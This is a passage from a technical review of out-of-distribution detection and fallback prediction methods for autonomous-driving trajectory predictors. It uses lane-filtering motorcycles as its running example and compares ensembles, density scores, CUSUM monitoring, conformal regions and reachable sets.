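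|---|---|---|---|
| China (training location) | 87.7% | 0.318 | 0.068 |
| Bulgaria | 88.0% | 0.299 | 0.100 |
| United States | 82.6% | 0.429 | 0.148 |

In Bulgaria, the predictor was slightly more confident than at the intersection it had trained on, but disagreement between copies of the predictor was almost 50% higher. Disagreement therefore indicated a change that confidence did not. The Chinese recordings include motorcycles, so this tested the predictor on new places, not on a type of road user missing from the training data.

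Disagreement between the copies was less useful for detecting wrong manoeuvre predictions at the familiar intersection. Its AUROC was 86.4%, compared with 91.8% for distrusting predictions with a low top probability. Many mistakes in familiar traffic probably come from real ambiguity, for which all the copies give similarly uncertain predictions.

The predictor's design also affects how well its uncertainty identifies poor forecasts. Shao and colleagues ranked trajectory forecasts by how widely the predicted paths spread, then discarded the most uncertain ones first. This achieved 78% of the improvement that a perfect ranking would have given for an ensemble of Trajectron++ models, but only 27% for PGP, which samples many paths and clusters them before output. They suggest that the sampling and clustering distort the spread.

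An ensemble may not help with a motorcycle moving out to filter between lanes. All five copies would have learned from the same cars that this drift means a lane change, so they would probably make the same wrong prediction. Their predictions are likely to differ only if the input contains something cars never do, such as riding along the line between two lanes.

#### Density in feature space

Familiarity can also be measured directly, by how close an input lies to the training examples. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, do this with the predictor's own internal summary of the scene. The first part of their network compresses a road user's track, neighbours and nearby lanes into 128 numbers, called features. After training, they describe the features of the training examples with a density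 $q$, built from six overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A new road user with features $h$ gets the score

$$s = -\log q(h)$$

which is high when $h$ lies far from every cluster. The calculation takes 0.05 milliseconds and leaves the predictor unchanged. An ensemble of five has to run five predictors.

The density score was tested on Shifts, a dataset made for this purpose. The training data comes from Moscow in dry weather, and the unfamiliar test scenes add rain, snow and other cities such as Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The density score reached an AUROC of 56.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Two ensembles of five models, which used the models' confidence as the score, reached 52.1% and 50.9%. The test may be partly responsible for these low scores, since a car can drive much the same in rain as on a dry day. The predictor's average error was only about 20% higher in the unfamiliar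 scenes.

Wiederer and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate the size of the predictor's error from the same 128 features. It was almost useless for recognising unfamiliar scenes, with an AUROC of 52.3%, but much better than the density score at ranking forecasts by their actual error. They conclude that one score isn't enough for both tasks and recommend running the two in parallel.

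Shao, Li and Wang (2023), in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, give their error estimator the forecast path as well, and train the estimator to predict the error at each future moment. They freeze the predictor first, so adding the estimator does not change the forecasts. But an error estimator learns from the errors in its training data. If the predictor was usually right about cars drifting towards the line, the estimator will predict a small error for a motorcycle doing the same.

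A density score has a different limitation, because its features contain only information from the input. The Shifts predictor receives each road user's position, velocity and acceleration, and whether it is a vehicle or a pedestrian, but not its width. A motorcycle and a car with the same track and surroundings would therefore get identical features and scores.

#### Gradients from forecasting the past

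Training measures a network's error, called the loss, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The gradient measures how strongly the loss would respond to small changes in the network's values. Unfamiliar inputs often produce large gradients, so a large gradient may be a warning sign. However, calculating the loss requires the road user's actual future, which is unknown when the prediction is made.

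*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the track that the car has already observed. A second output network, added after the predictor is trained, forecasts the later half of the track from the earlier half. Because the true later half is known, the method can calculate a loss and its gradient with respect to the values entering the last layer. It uses the length of that gradient as the score.

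On Shifts, the score based on the gradient of the loss reached an AUROC of 71.0%, the best of the methods compared. The loss alone reached only 51.0%, so the score measures more than how badly the network forecast the past.

Another experiment by De Vita and colleagues is closer to the motorcycle problem because it removed kinds of movement from the training data. They took right turns, left turns or speeds above the median out of the first Argoverse dataset, retrained the predictor each time and tested whether the score could be used to detect the missing movement. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for high speeds.

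In those tests, however, the unfamiliar movements often had lower gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the result on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge properly after they had removed so much data. Whatever the cause, a developer would need to know in advance whether high or low values are the warning sign, and could only guess without motorcycles to test on.

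The score did much better at anticipating crashes in a driving simulator. One second before impact, it separated 1,000 runs that ended in a collision from 1,000 safe ones with an AUROC of at least 95.8% in each of three settings: merging, an intersection and a roundabout. The added network had trained only on safe runs, so it had no examples of how a vehicle moves just before a crash. A filtering rider's movement may differ much less from normal car movement than that of a vehicle about to crash.

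#### Evidential learning and ISAP

The softmax gives no indication of how much evidence lies behind its percentages. Evidential learning does. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$, which works roughly like a count of similar training examples. The probability of a class is its share of the total, and the total $\alpha_0$ indicates how familiar the input is:

$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

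Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, apply this to traffic with a system called ISAP (Interpretable Self-Aware Prediction). Its classes are 64 candidate paths. The numbers come from

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, r(z \mid c)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$, $z$ is a short summary of the input, and $r(z \mid c)$ is the density of that class's training examples around $z$. The 1 is a starting value that every class gets without any evidence.

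In a hypothetical case with three classes, the training data contains 8,000 examples of "keep lane", 1,000 of "change left" and 1,000 of "change right".

| Input | Densities | $\alpha$ | Total $\alpha_0$ | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.01, 0.001, 0.001 | 81, 2, 2 | 85 | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.00001 for each class | 1.08, 1.01, 1.01 | 3.1 | 0.35 |

For the unfamiliar input, the evidence falls almost to zero and the three classes get nearly equal probabilities. An ordinary softmax doesn't tend to do this. The difference comes from a constraint on $r$ that each density must add up to one over all possible summaries, so it can't be high everywhere. A learned function called a normalising flow enforces this constraint, so the method needs no examples of unfamiliar traffic during training.

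ISAP calculates the evidence three times, using separate four-number summaries of the road user's past movement, the map and the surrounding traffic. During training, three extra networks try to reconstruct these inputs, which forces each summary to retain information about its own part of the scene. ISAP averages the three sets of $\alpha$ to make its prediction. An engineer can read the three evidence totals separately to find out which part of the scene was unfamiliar.

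Averaging can hide unfamiliar movement. Suppose the past movement is unfamiliar, with the $\alpha$ values from the second row of the table, while the map and surrounding traffic are familiar, with those from the first. The average is (54.4, 1.7, 1.7), and the top probability is still 0.94. A developer who wants to detect a rider moving unusually on an ordinary road should therefore set an alarm on each separate total as well as the combined one.

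Itkina and Kochenderfer ran two tests with the nuScenes dataset. In the first, the training data contained only road users that had moved less than 10 metres in the past second, and the unfamiliar ones were faster. In the second, the training data came from Singapore and excluded roundabouts, while the unfamiliar scenes came from Boston and included them. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar cases:

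| Score | Faster road users | Boston roundabout scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability of an ordinary predictor | 24.1% | 69.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 69.3% | 55.2% |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.3% | 55.3% |
| Evidence from one undivided summary | 91.9% | 75.6% |
| ISAP | 95.5% | 83.8% |

The 24.1% is well below the level of guessing, so the ordinary predictor tended to be more confident about the fast road users missing from its training data than about the slow ones it had trained on. ISAP did best in both tests and needs only one run of the network, but it was slightly less accurate in the first test, where the final error rose from 9.5 to 10.2 metres. Itkina and Kochenderfer warn that normalising flows can be brittle and slow to train.

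Unlike vehicle type, speed and road layout are plainly present in the input. A motorcycle may differ from a car mainly in its width or in how it will behave a few seconds later. In one of ISAP's examples, a road user was moving faster than anything in the training data, but the evidence from the surrounding traffic stayed high because many cars close together are common at low speed. A traffic jam around a filtering motorcycle would look just as ordinary. The rider's position relative to the lane line would be unusual, but a four-number summary may not retain it.

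High evidence is also only a weak sign that a prediction is correct. When Itkina and Kochenderfer used evidence to separate correct from incorrect predictions for familiar road users, the AUROC was 62.1% in the first test and 57.5% in the second.

### Checks on past errors

A system can check a three-second forecast three seconds later by comparing it with where the road user actually went. One large error is weak evidence of a problem, since drivers sometimes brake or swerve without warning, but a run of large errors suggests that the model has stopped working for this road user. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control, adds up this evidence over time.

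It requires two distributions, $f_0$ for the errors the predictor makes in familiar traffic and $f_1$ for the errors it would make after something has changed. At each step, it adds the logarithm of their ratio for the latest error $e_t$ to a running total:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}\right)$$

An error that fits $f_1$ better than $f_0$ raises the total $W_t$, and one that fits $f_0$ better lowers it. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of good forecasts does not delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when $W_t$ reaches a chosen threshold.

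Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and a mean that rises from 0.5 to 1.5 metres at the change. The log-likelihood ratio for an error of $e_t$ metres is then $4(e_t - 1)$, so any error above one metre counts as evidence of a change.

| Step | Error (m) | Amount added | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
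| 4 | 1.6 | +2.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | +2.0 | 6.0 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm goes off at the fifth step, after three large errors. If the error at step 4 had been 0.5 metres, the total would have dropped back to zero.

#### Choosing the threshold

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply this kind of method to real trajectory-prediction datasets, in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They cite a theorem on the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. With a threshold of $b$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^b$ steps, and the delay in detecting a real change is roughly $b$ divided by a constant that measures how different the two distributions are. In the example above, the constant is 2.

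The table applies these formulas to the example, with ten readings per second and 20 observed road users. The delays are approximate because their formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

| Threshold | Delay (steps) | Time between false alarms, one road user | With 20 road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 15 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 10 | 5 | 37 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 15 | 7.5 | 91 hours | 4.5 hours |

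A few more tenths of a second of delay would remove nearly all the false alarms if, as the theorem assumes, $f_0$ and $f_1$ were correct and successive errors were independent. But two real forecasts made a tenth of a second apart cover almost the same future, so a single unexpected swerve produces a run of large errors. False alarms would probably be much more common than the table suggests.

Guo and colleagues tested the method with two predictors on ApolloScape (recordings of Chinese city traffic), NGSIM and nuScenes. To create unfamiliar cases, they took ordinary vehicle tracks and moved one past position slightly to mislead the predictor, which more than doubled the average forecast error. They compared detection methods at the same average time to a false alarm. On ApolloScape, CUSUM detected the change in 3 steps when it had accurate distributions for both kinds of error, and in 8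 when it had only rough ones. Two common statistical tests took 15 and 50 steps.

These are averages, but in one illustrated run the alarm came after 14 steps. The duration of a step depends on the recording. nuScenes has two readings per second, so 3 steps take 1.5 seconds and 14 steps take 7 seconds.

Nobody knows $f_1$ for motorcycles, because estimating it would require recordings of how the predictor fails on them. Guo and colleagues offer a version of the detector that assumes only a minimum increase in the error. It uses the error distribution for familiar data, shifted upwards by that minimum. When the true increase was 2.5, the detector caught it with an assumed minimum of 1 but not with 5 or 10, so it is safer for a developer to assume a small increase.

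#### When familiar traffic has large errors too

A predictor's errors vary in size, even in familiar traffic. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the errors fall into a low-error group and a high-error group. The high-error group ranged from 5.9% of errors for one predictor on NGSIM's motorways to 42.3% for the other on ApolloScape's city streets. Guo and Su could not use the number of nearby road users or their speeds to tell when the errors would switch groups.

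This makes it hard to choose a single threshold. One that suits a quiet motorway will cause constant alarms at a busy junction, while one that suits the junction will delay alarms on the motorway. Mode-aware CUSUM first estimates which group the latest error belongs to. It then updates a running total for that group and compares it with the group's own threshold, which adapts to recent errors.

In simulations where errors alternated between the groups but tended to stay in one for a while before switching, the average detection delay fell from 18.7 steps to 11.2, and false alarms were about half as frequent. When the errors stayed in one group throughout, the delay barely changed, at 11.8 steps compared with 12.3.

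Most alarms were still false. Averaged across all thresholds, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 5% to 11% for one predictor and from 8% to 20% for the other. In a test of how much the method must know in advance, the delay was 8.2 steps with an accurate $f_1$ and 12.4 without one, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.035 per step. By Guo and Su's definition of the rate, that is one false alarm about every 29 steps.

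*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) does not use $f_1$. Its detector, DC-MMD, collects errors in blocks of 50 and measures how much their distribution differs from that of errors in familiar traffic. Because it compares pairs of successive errors, it can also detect when errors switch between low and high more often than usual, even if the overall distribution of error sizes stays the same. It adds up the differences across blocks as CUSUM does.

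The next table compares all three methods using figures from the 2026 paper. It gives the share of familiar cases that each method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Method | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM (2024) | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Mode-aware CUSUM (2025) | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| DC-MMD (2026) | 24% | 31% | 39% |

The methods are improving steadily, but even the best one wrongly flags about a quarter of familiar cases on motorways. Guo and Su also report that DC-MMD cuts the detection delay by 15 to 35%, to about 17 steps in some tests. That is less than one block, although the algorithm they describe can raise an alarm only at the end of a block. The figure may come from a version with overlapping blocks, which they mention when discussing computing time. The comparison between methods is safer to rely on than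 the absolute delay.

All three papers created unfamiliar cases by making small changes to ordinary tracks. Such changes are designed to cause large errors, so each detector had a clear signal to find. The papers provide little evidence about road users whose movements are predicted well at some times and badly at others, as a motorcycle's may be.

### Applying the checks to a motorcycle

A motorcycle riding in the middle of its lane at the speed of traffic would probably trigger neither kind of check. Its track resembles a car's, so density and evidence are high, and the forecasts are mostly right, so errors stay small. The lack of a warning is appropriate because the prediction can be trusted as long as the rider keeps riding that way, but it doesn't show whether the rider will do so for the next few seconds.

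The danger arises when the rider starts moving towards the line, because the predictor becomes confident and wrong and neither check gives a warning. A score based on the track changes little, since the input still resembles that of a car changing lane. A check on past errors can examine only forecasts from when the rider was following the lane, so it finds nothing wrong.

Once the motorcycle has settled on the line, a score is more likely to detect that the prediction should not be trusted, provided the input and features preserve the motorcycle's position between the two slow cars. Evidence for the error check also begins to accumulate, but the check may be too slow.

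Suppose traffic is moving at 10 km/h and a motorcycle filters through it at 30 km/h, gaining 5.6 metres per second on the automated car. The car starts tracking it 30 metres behind. If the predictor needs two seconds of tracking data to make a forecast, and the check compares that forecast with the motorcycle's actual movement over the next three seconds, the first error is available after five seconds. With ten readings per second, the third large error arrives at 5.2 seconds. Three large errors were enough to trigger the alarm in the worked example, but at 5.2 seconds the motorcycle is only about a metre behind the car.

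Checking only the first second of each forecast would give an error measurement two seconds earlier, with the motorcycle still 13 metres away, but errors are smaller over one second. If a rider 1.6 metres off-centre and moving outwards at 0.9 m/s settles on the lane line, the forecast is wrong by only 0.75 metres a second later. The CUSUM from the worked example would count an error that small as evidence that the predictor is working normally. Developers would have to fit separate error distributions for short forecasts, where a mistake is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

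The running total also starts from zero for each new road user. Guo and colleagues tested long sequences, and in the run they illustrate, the change comes at step 490. A passing motorcycle may be in view for only a few dozen readings. Developers could add up errors across all the motorcycles a fleet encounters, if the perception system labels them as motorcycles. That would reveal a general weakness of the predictor, but only after it had made errors on the first motorcycles it encountered.

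An alarm is a reason to distrust a prediction, but it doesn't show that the road user is a motorcycle, because either kind of check can also flag an ordinary car. ISAP's scores flag a car that is faster than those in the training data, even if the forecast is good. CUSUM flags a car that swerves around debris, and that alarm is justified because the forecast was wrong.

Adding the measured width to a density score would probably flag a motorcycle much sooner, perhaps as soon as the car has a clear view of it. But the score would then flag every motorcycle, including those riding in the middle of a lane, for which the predictions are mostly sound. These extra flags are more acceptable if the car responds by leaving a little more room than if it brakes.

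When unfamiliar road users are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 road users are filtering motorcycles, and DC-MMD's motorway rates apply to them. The detector would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 2,400 other road users. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more motorcycles or catch them later. Developers can measure false alarms using the familiar traffic data they already have, but they need recordings of motorcycles to measure how many the detector misses.

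## Predicting motion without knowing the vehicle type

When an alarm indicates that an intention prediction may be unreliable, the car still needs a forecast of the motorcycle's motion. It can get one from a fallback predictor, a simpler method that needs few or no recorded examples of the vehicle type. Fallbacks differ in their assumptions about how vehicles move. The more cautious ones assume less but leave the car less room to maneuver.

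### Constant velocity

The simplest fallback, constant velocity, assumes that a road user will keep its current speed and direction. It needs no type label, map or training data. This forecast is right for a motorcycle filtering steadily along the line between two lanes, whereas the car-based formula from earlier gives the rider a 38% chance of changing lane. On the Italian data in *CAMNet*, constant velocity also had a lower error than the learned predictors did before they were retrained.

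A constant-velocity forecast fails whenever the rider changes speed or direction. When a rider drifts outwards to filter through traffic, it extends the drift into the next lane, which is the same mistake made by a predictor that forecasts a lane change. The constant-velocity error is corrected faster, though, because the forecast straightens as soon as the rider stops moving sideways.

Braking causes larger errors. If a rider filtering at 30 km/h meets a closed gap and brakes at 4 m/s², the motorcycle stops after about 9 metres. The constant-velocity forecast puts it 25 metres ahead after three seconds, which is 16 metres too far. The method also gives a single path with no indication of how wrong it might be. In *SPOT*, Koschi and Althoff consider such simple forecasts potentially good enough for choosing a driving strategy, but not for ensuring that a planned movement is safe.

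### Physics-based motion models

A physics-based model can follow a curve. The most common one for cars is, confusingly, called the bicycle model, because it merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. It describes a vehicle by its position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$, which change at these rates:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}, \quad \dot{v} = a$$

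Here $\delta$ is the steering angle, $L$ is the distance between the front and rear wheels, and $a$ is the acceleration. The model assumes that the vehicle moves in the direction it points, and it has no term for a motorcycle's lean.

An observer in another car can't see the steering angle, but can estimate the turn rate $\dot{\theta}$ from the vehicle's track. The prediction then doesn't depend on the wheelbase, and its main assumption is that the turn will continue. That assumption suits a car on a bend better than a motorcycle swerving briefly into a gap. For a motorcycle turning at 0.2 radians per second at 30 km/h, the predicted position after two seconds is 3.3 metres to the side, nearly a lane's width, even if the rider straightens up after half a second. In a short swerve, assuming a constant turn rate can therefore give a worse prediction than assuming constant velocity.

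#### The physics-guided causal model

Another option is to build the equations into a neural network. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this to make predictions more reliable in unfamiliar cities. The first of the model's two main parts separates map features that matter everywhere from those specific to a city. During training, it replaces half of the map features with random numbers and penalises the network if its forecast changes, so the network learns to rely on the other half. The second part uses the bicycle model to generate six rough paths, then adjusts them to fit the scene.

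Zong and colleagues trained the model on recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it on nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. The closest of its six predicted paths ended 2.21 metres from the true position on average, compared with 2.62 metres for the best competing model. In a separate comparison, removing the physics-based part raised the error from 2.01 to 2.53 metres.

The equations probably help less with an unfamiliar vehicle than with an unfamiliar city. They fix how speed and heading change a vehicle's position, but a neural network supplies the turn rate and acceleration, which it learns from the training data. If that data contains only cars, the rough paths will turn and accelerate as cars do. Zong and colleagues did not test unfamiliar vehicle types and acknowledge that the bicycle model may not capture the complex dynamics of real vehicles.

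### Inferring the goal from the movement

Bayesian inference can use evidence from the encounter in place of training data. The method in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) starts with a list of places a moving target might be heading for, then estimates which is most likely and how directly the target moves towards it.

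For each goal, the probability of a step depends on the extra distance $\Delta$ that it adds to the journey:

$$P(\text{step} \mid \text{goal}, \alpha) \propto e^{-\alpha\Delta}$$

If the goal is 100 metres away, and still 99 metres away after a two-metre step, the step has added one metre to the route. A high $\alpha$ means the target keeps close to the shortest path, and a low $\alpha$ means it wanders. After each step, the method updates its estimates of the goal and $\alpha$, allowing for a small chance that the goal has changed. It then simulates several hundred future paths, with more paths leading to the more likely goals.

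Yin and colleagues ran 500 simulations in which the target changed its goal along the way. Their method gave the true goal an average probability of 34%, compared with 17% for a version that assumed a fixed goal and a fixed $\alpha$. Allowing only the goal to change raised the probability to 31%, which accounts for most of the gain. They also tested the method on recorded pedestrians, a drone and a four-legged robot, but not on road vehicles.

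On the road, the list of goals could cause the same problem as a fixed list of manoeuvre classes. Suppose the list contains only the centres of two lanes, and a motorcycle rides along the line between them. Each step fits both goals equally well, so the probabilities stay at 50% each. Now suppose the list also includes the strip between the lanes, and each step is twice as likely under that goal as under either of the others. The strip's probability then rises from one third to 89% after four steps. The method can therefore recognise filtering, or riding between lanes, without any recordings of motorcycles, but only if a developer has included the strip in the list.

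The method also doesn't learn how fast a motorcycle can move, because $\alpha$ describes how direct a path is, not a limit on speed or acceleration. Yin and colleagues converted steps into seconds for the pedestrian data using the average walking speed in each dataset. An average speed taken from cars would make the forecast too slow for faster vehicles, such as the two-wheelers in the Chennai traffic.

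### Conformal prediction regions

Conformal prediction keeps the original forecast but draws a region around it that should contain the true position a chosen share of the time. To set the size of the region, a developer runs the predictor on $n$ recorded road users that were not in its training data and ranks its errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of $1-\varepsilon$, the radius is the error at rank

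$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recorded errors and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is two metres, the region is a circle with a radius of two metres around the predicted position.

The guarantee requires the recorded errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that all 100 are equally likely to have come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, because larger errors produce a larger circle.

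A vehicle type missing from the data breaks this condition. If all 99 recorded road users were cars, a motorcycle's error is not guaranteed to be equally likely to take any rank among theirs. The 90% coverage would still hold for cars, but forecasts of a motorcycle's position could be three metres off whenever it filters between lanes of traffic, and the two-metre circle would then miss it every time.

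Adding a few motorcycles to the recordings restores the guarantee for traffic with the same mix, but only on average across all road users. If five of every 1,000 road users are motorcycles, the region could miss all five and still cover 90% of the total.

A developer can instead calculate a separate radius for each type. Each type then needs at least 9 examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. The 39 motorcyclists in the Argoverse 2 evaluation would be enough for a 95% region but not for a 99% one. With no examples, $k$ is 1 and there are no errors to rank, so only a region of unlimited size has a guarantee.

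Adaptive versions of the method widen the region after each miss and can maintain the chosen coverage over a long period, even when the data are not exchangeable. But a filtering motorcycle may pass the car before the region has grown enough.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its movement. Calculating it requires no probabilities or examples of how the vehicle usually behaves. Since other drivers' control inputs are unknown, the usual approach is to assume the worst case, as *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) explains.

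Much of the work on this method for road traffic comes from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, including Althoff and Magdici (2016), in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*. In its simplest form, the method limits only acceleration. The reachable set at time $t$ is then a circle with centre $c$ and radius $r$:

$$c(t) = p_0 + v_0 t, \qquad r(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\max}\,t^2$$

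The centre is where the vehicle would be if it moved from position $p_0$ at constant velocity $v_0$. The radius is how far from the centre it could get by accelerating, braking or steering as hard as the limit $a_{\max}$ allows.

After two seconds, the circle for a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s is centred 20 metres ahead of where it started. An acceleration limit of 4 m/s² gives a radius of 8 metres, so the vehicle can get up to 28 metres ahead. Raising the limit to 8 m/s² doubles the radius and extends that distance to 36 metres. A limit of 4 m/s² chosen for ordinary cars therefore leaves out 8 metres of road that a quick motorcycle could reach. If the automated car plans to pull into that space, the plan will pass the check even though the motorcycle could get there first.

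#### What the guarantee covers

If the car's planned path never overlaps with another vehicle's reachable set, they can't collide as long as that vehicle stays within the assumed limits. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses reachable sets to check driving decisions made by a language model, likewise guarantees safety only for behaviour that fits its assumed traffic rules and models.

Althoff and Magdici tested their predicted sets on 1,074 vehicles from NGSIM, looking two seconds ahead, and no vehicle left its set. They assumed a maximum acceleration of 10 m/s², roughly the limit of tyre grip. This is good evidence that the sets work for motorway traffic made up mostly of cars, but NGSIM contains very few motorcycles.

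Practical systems add other limits to keep the sets small. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) calculates one set for each group of limits and keeps only the area where the sets overlap. It allows accelerations of up to 8 m/s² for all motor vehicles, but assumes that limited engine power reduces forward acceleration at speeds above 7 m/s. For bicycles, it allows up to 3.5 m/s² and a top speed of 12 m/s.

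The table applies these limits to the same vehicle, again with an initial speed of 10 m/s and a prediction horizon of two seconds. It leaves out road speed limits, which Koschi and Althoff also include.

| Limits | Furthest position ahead |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 28.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 36.0 m |
| Koschi and Althoff, motor vehicle | 28.8 m |
| Koschi and Althoff, bicycle | 23.4 m |

The engine limit removes nearly all of the extra distance that the higher acceleration limit allows. This limit corresponds to 56 watts per kilogram, but a 75-kilowatt motorcycle that weighs 280 kg with its rider has about 270, so it could leave the set by accelerating hard. Althoff and Magdici suggest dropping the engine limit when a vehicle's power is hard to estimate. This is sensible for an unknown type because dropping a limit can only enlarge the set and never removes a position the vehicle could reach.

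The bicycle row shows that reachable sets can still depend on the type label. If the perception system labels a motorcycle as a bicycle, the set ends more than 12 metres short of where a quick motorcycle could be. For an unknown vehicle, the safest choice is to use the loosest limit of any plausible type.

Koschi and Althoff's system also loosens a limit when it detects a road user exceeding it. If a vehicle exceeds the acceleration limit, the new limit is the measured value plus 0.5 m/s². On four test drives near Munich, this happened in 0.03% of about 91,000 predictions for moving motor vehicles. Koschi and Althoff do not give a separate figure for motorcycles. Across all the limits, most violations came from measurement errors or incomplete map data. Loosening the limit helps with the next prediction, but the predicted set was already too small when the vehicle began to accelerate.

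#### A rule that filtering breaks

Reachable sets have an important advantage over intention predictors because they don't need a list of manoeuvres. By default, Koschi and Althoff let a vehicle move anywhere across neighbouring lanes that run in the same direction. This includes the strip between lanes, so their sets can cover filtering and weaving without defining either as a manoeuvre.

One of their traffic rules can remove part of that strip again. Koschi and Althoff assume that a vehicle behind or beside the automated car will not enter the car's lane until it is a safe distance ahead, so the prediction excludes the full width of that lane, starting at the car's rear bumper. An average two-wheeler from the Chennai recordings, riding exactly on the line, would have 37 centimetres of its width in the excluded area. The check could then approve a small movement by the car towards the line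 while the motorcycle is alongside. Koschi and Althoff list adjustments for most broken rules, but not for this one.

Switching the rule off for road users that might filter between lanes would allow for the motorcycle, but the rule also keeps the car moving in multi-lane traffic. With an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², the set of positions that an average car in the next lane could reach extends across the 1.65-metre gap between the two cars in 0.64 seconds. Without the rule, almost any vehicle in the next lane could block the car's path within a second.

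#### When the sets leave no way forward

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives an example of this problem. A pedestrian is on a zebra crossing as two automated cars approach, and the pedestrian's reachable set is so large that neither car can proceed. The paper builds smaller sets from recordings of pedestrian behavior, but this isn't possible for a type of road user with no recordings.

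Koschi and Althoff found a safe path in most situations on their test drives, but they calculated the paths afterwards and did not let the system steer. In one of the few failures, the system had no information about who had right of way, so an oncoming vehicle's set extended across the car's lane. The map also had no lane for a nearby cyclist, so the system dropped the road limits for that cyclist and used a much larger set. An unfamiliar vehicle that breaks several assumptions would have a similar effect.

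Shorter forecasts help because the radius grows with the square of time. With a limit of 8 m/s², it is 16 metres after two seconds but one metre after half a second. In one demonstration, Althoff and Magdici planned five seconds ahead using an ordinary forecast, but calculated reachable sets for only the first half second. A car can do this safely only if it always has an escape manoeuvre ready. It must also recalculate the sets often. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) does so at every update. Koschi and Althoff's calculation took about 10 milliseconds on average for a two-second forecast.

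### Learning when to use the fallback

A car with both a learned predictor and a fallback needs a way to choose between them. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (APE), Li, Li and colleagues (2024) train a separate routing network to make that choice. APE combines a neural predictor, such as MTR, with a constant-velocity model. The routing network scores both forecasts for the scene, and APE uses the one with the higher score.

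The routing network trains at the same time as the predictor. For each training example, the system compares the neural and constant-velocity forecasts with the vehicle's actual motion, and the routing network learns to give the more accurate one a higher score. The neural forecasts are often worse than constant velocity early in training and usually better later, so training the two networks together lets the routing network learn from both cases. Otherwise, it might learn to choose the neural forecast every time.

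Li and colleagues trained APE on one dataset and tested it on another, with only vehicles. The table gives the average error in metres at the end of the forecast, using the closest path when a method outputs several.

| Method | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.88 | 9.79 |
| Constant velocity (no training) | 8.04 | 16.64 |
| Switching on ensemble disagreement | 9.98 | 14.97 |
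| APE with MTR | 7.14 | 8.38 |

Neither MTR nor constant velocity was better in both tests, but APE improved on the better of the two by 11% in one test and 14% in the other. Switching whenever three copies of MTR disagreed was less accurate than always using the better method. APE's errors were still large compared with those of an MTR model trained and tested on the same dataset, which were 0.84 metres on Argoverse and 1.53 metres on Waymo. For any single prediction, APE can't be more accurate than the better of its two forecasts, and on familiar data it was slightly worse than MTR alone.

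The switch is also a learned model, so it can fail on a motorcycle for the same reason as the predictor. In data from cars, a vehicle on the line between two lanes is usually halfway through a lane change, so the switch may learn to choose the neural forecast there. For a motorcycle filtering along the line, constant velocity would be the better choice. When the rider is still moving out towards the line, both forecasts put the motorcycle in the next lane, so even a perfect switch would not help.

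APE did badly when Zong and colleagues tested it against their physics-guided model. On nuScenes, its average error over the whole path was 3.66 metres, compared with 0.90 for their model and 1.36 for MTR alone. They conclude that APE's routing function "struggles" to choose the best forecast in unfamiliar places.

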